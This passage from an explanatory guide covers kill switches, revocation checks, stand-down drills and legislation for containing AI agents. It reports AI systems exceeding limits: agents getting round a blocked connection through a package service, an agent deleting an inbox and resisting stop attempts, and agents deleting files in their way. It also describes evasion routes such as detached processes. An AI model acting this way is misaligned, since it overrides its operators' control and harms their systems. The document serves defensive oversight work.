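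The checking machine should keep its records where neither the agent nor the gateways can alter them. Abak points out that a different process name or signing key doesn't make an observer independent.

Suppose the security lead issues the order at 3:10 and the first check, thirty seconds later, gives these results:

| Target | Delivery | Enforcement | Test request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository gateway | Confirmed | Applied | Refused |
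| Merge-queue fence | Confirmed | Applied | Refused |
| Ticket gateway, first copy | Confirmed | Applied | Refused |
| Ticket gateway, second copy | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Accepted |
| Cloud gateway | Confirmed | Applied | Refused |
| Supplier's service | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Not possible |

Four of the six obligations are confirmed and two are unconfirmed. The verdict is "not quiescent" because the second copy of the ticket gateway accepted a request under the old epoch.

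By 3:11 that copy's lease has expired, the resent order has reached it, and it rejects a second test. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an observation window that opened at 3:10 still contains a violation. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the copy can now give a positive report, provided its log accounts for every edit it accepted before its fence was in place. The lead should search that log for edits by the supplier's agent, which was still running and could have used the same gap.

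If everything else is accounted for, the overall verdict at quarter past three is "indeterminate", because the supplier hasn't shown whether its task has ended. The lead can report that the agent's old authority no longer works at the company's three gateways and list the supplier's systems as unresolved. The ticket gateway should keep refusing the supplier's handle in the meantime.

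## Deciding whether the controls are good enough to deploy

Before the company runs the maintenance agent again, it has to decide how much access the agent can safely have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a minimum standard. It considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The company still has to work out how to show that it can contain the agent.

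### An acceptance table

Each failed test in this table rules out particular kinds of access, but the agent can sometimes still be deployed without them. If the controls are weak, an agent that only drafts changes can do less damage than one that deploys them.

| Requirement | Test | Pass condition | What to withhold after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement outside the agent's trust domain | Run a test program as root in each of the agent's virtual machines and have it try to change the firewall, the gateways and the switch | Nothing outside the virtual machine changes, and the operator can still pause it | Shells, public packages and anything else that could bring in hostile code |
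| Complete mediation | Attempt every kind of effect without the gateway, from a shell, a script and a child process, and through shared services | Every attempt fails | Write access to any system that an attempt reached |
| Coverage of descendants | Have the agent start a detached process, a scheduled job, a sub-agent on another host and a remote task, then stop the agent | None of them can produce an effect, and nothing restarts | The kind of background work or delegation that survived |
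| Bounded revocation time in a partition | Cut off each gateway, revoke the agent's authority and keep sending test requests | The gateway refuses every request once the agreed time limit has passed | Any action through that gateway that staff can't undo |
| Correct withdrawal of delegated authority | Give one agent authority from two teams, then withdraw each grant alone and both together | Exactly the right permissions end each time | Agents that serve more than one team |
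| Evidence at the effect | Revoke authority while a fault, unknown to the people checking, keeps one gateway from applying it | The report identifies the gateway and every effect that got through | Unattended work that staff can't undo |
| An authenticated and available switch | Send forged, repeated and unauthorised orders, then a real one while the usual console is down | Only the real order works, and it works within the agreed time | All unattended work |

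The company should set the time limits from its exposure budget before testing, or it may be tempted to accept whatever times the tests produce.

The last requirement covers two failures. An attacker can shut down the company's work if anyone can trigger the switch, but if only one device can trigger it, the operator may not reach that device in time. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes an agent that began deleting the entire inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. By Yue's account, many attempts to stop it failed, and she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

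The maintenance agent updates the company's internal software, which could include the login system that operators use to reach the kill switch. If a bad update broke that system, nobody could sign in to stop the agent. The company therefore needs a second way to reach the switch that uses separate credentials and doesn't depend on any software the agent maintains.

A few successful tests don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If a control passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

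p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The formula gives about 14 per cent after 20 clean tests and about 1 per cent after 300. It suits failures that depend on chance, such as a stop that arrives at an awkward moment. It is much less useful for hostile code, which can keep trying routes until one works. For the first two requirements, someone also has to examine the design and list every path out.

### The stand-down drill

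Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. It advises organisations to give agents no system access until they pass, and to run the drill with agents working as a team. Testing agents individually would have missed what the 1,200 OpenAI agents could do together after they found one another through a package service.

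An agent with no access can't show that it loses access, so the company should hold the first drill on a copy of its systems. For the maintenance agent, the drill could run as follows:

1. **Build the copy.** Use the same virtual machines and the same number of gateway copies, with a dummy repository, ticket system and cloud account.
2. **Give the agents a shared job that takes over an hour.** Upgrading a library that several programs depend on would make them delegate, queue work and use the package mirror. Include the support team's agent, because it shares the ticket sorter.
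3. **Add a program that plays the hostile code.** It runs as root in one virtual machine, starts a detached process, schedules a job, leaves instructions for another agent and tries every known way out. A well-behaved model in a drill is no evidence about a poisoned package, so this program shouldn't depend on the model's choices.
4. **Create a fault.** Cut off one gateway or disable the main console without telling the people who will respond.
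5. **Order the stop at a time they don't expect.** Measure how long detection, decision and propagation each take, and when the last effect occurs.
6. **Check the result from outside the agent.** Confirm with test requests that the gateways refuse the old authority, and account for earlier work.
7. **Practise the restart.** A second person should read the saved notes and agree to lift the denial before any agent runs again.

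The SANS Institute, a security training provider, lists readiness questions that suit such a drill. One is how long it would take to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when the organisation last did this for real. Another is what a randomly chosen service account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach, with someone timing how long it takes to find out. Long times in either case suggest that the inventory behind the kill switch is out of date.

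The company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model, the harness, a gateway or the agent's permissions. Stops that depend on timing need to be tested many times, which a script can do overnight. The parts that test people need fewer runs, but those people shouldn't know in advance when a run will happen.

### The maintenance agent at two levels of access

Suppose the company is considering two levels of access. At the "propose" level, the agent runs tests, edits tickets and drafts code changes, while people merge and deploy them. At the "deploy" level, it also merges and deploys changes by itself, including at night. A drill held on a Saturday gives these results:

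| Requirement | Result | Propose | Deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside enforcement | Root access in a virtual machine changed nothing outside it | Pass | Pass |
| Complete mediation | Every attempt to avoid the gateways failed | Pass | Pass |
| Descendants | All agents on company machines stopped, but the supplier couldn't show that its translation task had ended | Pass if the supplier's agent can't edit tickets | Pass on the same condition |
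| Partition | The ticket gateway refused requests after 60 seconds, the repository gateway after 10, and the cloud gateway at once | Pass | Pass |
| Delegated authority | The ticket sorter kept only the support team's permissions | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence at the effect | The report was correct, but it included a deployment that finished four minutes after the stop | Pass, as the agent can't deploy | Fail |
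| Switch | Both routes worked, but the on-call lead took 25 minutes to respond | Pass | Fail |

The company can approve the "propose" level. At one edit every two seconds, the ticket sorter could make up to 750 edits in 25 minutes. Restoring the tickets would be tedious, but staff could do it. The condition on the supplier is easy to meet if the supplier's agent returns translations and the company's own software writes them into the tickets.

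The lower level still needs the full isolation boundary because the agent can read private source code and run public packages. If a poisoned package sends that code out, revoking the agent's authority will not get it back. If either of the first two tests had failed, the company should have refused both levels.

The company should refuse the "deploy" level for now. One bad deployment in those 25 minutes could take down a service, and the drill showed that a deployment can go ahead after a stop. The report scores well as evidence, but the company was testing whether it could prevent the effect as well as find it.

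Two changes could reverse the decision. The company could let a monitor pause the agent without waiting for the on-call lead, and it could hold each deployment for five minutes behind a fence at the cloud account. Until another drill shows that both work, a person should release each deployment, though an urgent security fix may then have to wait until morning.

### What commercial switches cover

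Buying a product can help the company meet some of these requirements.

Okta's switch is manual, and policy violations or unusual behaviour won't trigger it. Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans to add automatic triggers but hasn't released any. The switch runs in the identity service, so it is safely outside the agent's trust domain. But using it leaves existing tokens valid, so on its own it passes the partition test only if those tokens are very short-lived.

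Accounts differ on whether CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can already shut down an agent on the machine where it runs or can only cut it off at CrowdStrike's gateway. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports the company's claims that the switch shuts down an agent on the machine where it runs and is available immediately.

A buyer can test whether a kill switch stops running code by starting a detached worker that never calls a model, triggering the switch, and checking the host for the worker. If it is still running, the switch has only cut off the agent's access to the model or the network.

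Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in its May 2026 version, fails the first requirement on its own because it runs inside the agent's process.

These controls don't help if nobody notices the problem. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time, and proving afterwards what it did. His emphasis is unsurprising because Mitiga sells detection, but it matches the exposure budget, in which detection and decision took up nearly all the time.

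### Official guidance and proposed laws

The most directly useful official text for someone running an agent is a blog post that the NCSC published on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it is interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Its recommendations match much of the design for the maintenance agent:

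- Always run agents in a sandbox. For especially risky work, DIGIT reports, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded beforehand.
- Deny network connections by default, and give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, as SC Media UK summarises the advice.
- Make named people or groups responsible for what an agent does, monitor risky work in real time, and keep the ability to halt it immediately.
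- Be ready to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Gulf News notes that the NCSC doesn't consider it enough to stop only the agent's own processes.

The proposed US laws mostly concern the companies that build models. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

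The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, carry out the order and confirm that it had. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

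The department would then have to verify the company's confirmation, for example through an audit or inspection. This is sensible because systems often report a stop that did not take effect. However, the bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the shutdown capability before an emergency.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an exact repeat of the Hugging Face attack therefore apparently wouldn't trigger the emergency power. An attack on another company's production machines is arguably no longer testing, but the bill would be better if it settled the point.

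The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House was unlikely to pass anything substantive before the November elections. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

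WLRN also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill aimed more directly at people who run agents. Two House members announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it when WLRN reported on it. The bill would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control agents. Its guidelines would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch that the company controls. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September and Rand Paul objected, which blocked that faster procedure but didn't defeat the bill. Semafor described a separate bill, from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only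 one with a chance before 2027. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

California has gone furthest on independent testing. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026, he signed an executive order asking state officials and experts to consider whether a mandatory kill switch would be feasible and effective if an independent organisation continually verified it, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order didn't require companies to install anything.

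The resulting report, published in November, recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it in court.

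California has no such power yet, and the report isn't binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The dispute over a mandatory switch

Supporters of a mandate argue that companies shouldn't be free to sell a powerful system they can't stop. A statement released by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the House bill's two sponsors, says that no law currently guarantees that companies can stop their systems. It also argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work.

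Lieu also argues that the government needs more precise powers than it has now. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu calls the directive a blunt trade instrument, with no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that would affect users around the world. The House bill would have officials consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

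Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. This is a good argument against promising the public a single switch, but a weaker one against the House bill, which makes each company responsible for its own systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill gives the government neither a universal switch nor direct access to developers' servers.

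Paul objected to the breadth of the requirement, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a committee study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. The House bill's financial thresholds would exempt most such software from the direct requirement, but many products depend on the large models the bill covers. Shutting down one of these models could disable every product that depends on it at once, including some in hospitals or power networks, so the bill tells officials to consider the disruption to critical infrastructure.

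Requiring model developers to be able to cut off their models seems justified for the largest systems, provided someone tests that capability regularly. Companies that use agents would still have to handle much of the problem, because cutting off the model doesn't stop the test worker or revoke the gateway credentials. The company should also practice losing its model suddenly as part of the drill, because an emergency order could interrupt its agents halfway through a deployment even if they had done nothing wrong.

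### Steering an agent before stopping it

Security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. The company says that if an attacker has taken over an agent, the system should stop it immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its assigned task too persistently, for example by deleting files that are in its way. In that case, the company prefers "agentic steering", which compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe alternative.

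In Check Point's own laboratory experiments, steering agents to an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action. The steered agents also completed their tasks nearly as often as agents without protection. The experiments compared two ways of handling a single action. They didn't test a commercial product or whether steering could replace a full stop.

The argument for steering depends largely on how much harm false stops do. An interrupted agent may leave a software migration half finished or a customer waiting. Check Point warns that people will work around a control that interrupts them too readily.

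False stops can outnumber real ones, even with a good monitor. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves hostile code, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of hostile tasks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 10,000 tasks, it will usually catch the hostile one and flag about 100 harmless ones. Those false alarms take 100 hours if each causes a full stop and an hour of checks, but less than three and a half hours if each causes a pause that a person can clear in two minutes.

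That favours a graduated response, but steering can fail because an agent may treat a refusal as another obstacle rather than accept a safe alternative. One of OpenAI's agents got around a blocked connection by using the package service. The gateways should therefore count refusals and pause an agent that keeps trying.

For the maintenance agent, the company could use three responses:

- **Refuse and redirect** when the agent makes one request outside its task, such as trying to close an unrelated ticket.
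- **Pause the virtual machine** after repeated refusals or when the monitor can't explain what the agent is doing. A person then reviews the case, and the pause continues until someone clears it.
- **Stop, revoke and isolate** when any of the agents tries to change the boundary, copies a credential or starts an unlisted process that resists termination.

The last response will sometimes turn out to be unnecessary, but it is the right default once there is evidence of hostile code, because that code may correctly identify the safe alternative and still not take it.

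### Models that anyone can run

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop serving it, but as Gulf News points out, that control doesn't automatically extend to copies other people run. If the company has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power may be able to run a copy.

The House bill only partly addresses this. Officials must consider how developers release their weights when updating the list of who and what the law covers. But the initial definition applies to companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and it isn't clear whether publishing a download would count. A small business hosting a released model would probably fall outside the definition because it earns less than $500 million from the model. Even if the law covered the original developer,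 an order to shut down the model would not reach copies on other people's machines.

The company can do little to stop an outsider's agent that runs on such a copy, but it can refuse the agent's requests, detect attacks and limit what a successful attack could reach. Rebholz similarly advises controlling the agents one owns and keeping other people's out.

The maintenance agent could also use an open-weight model on the company's own servers. The company would then be responsible for stopping the model as well as the agent, since no provider could cut off the model's output. It would need to list the model's server as a separate target and put it behind the isolation boundary, because hostile code that could reach the server might use it to run another agent.
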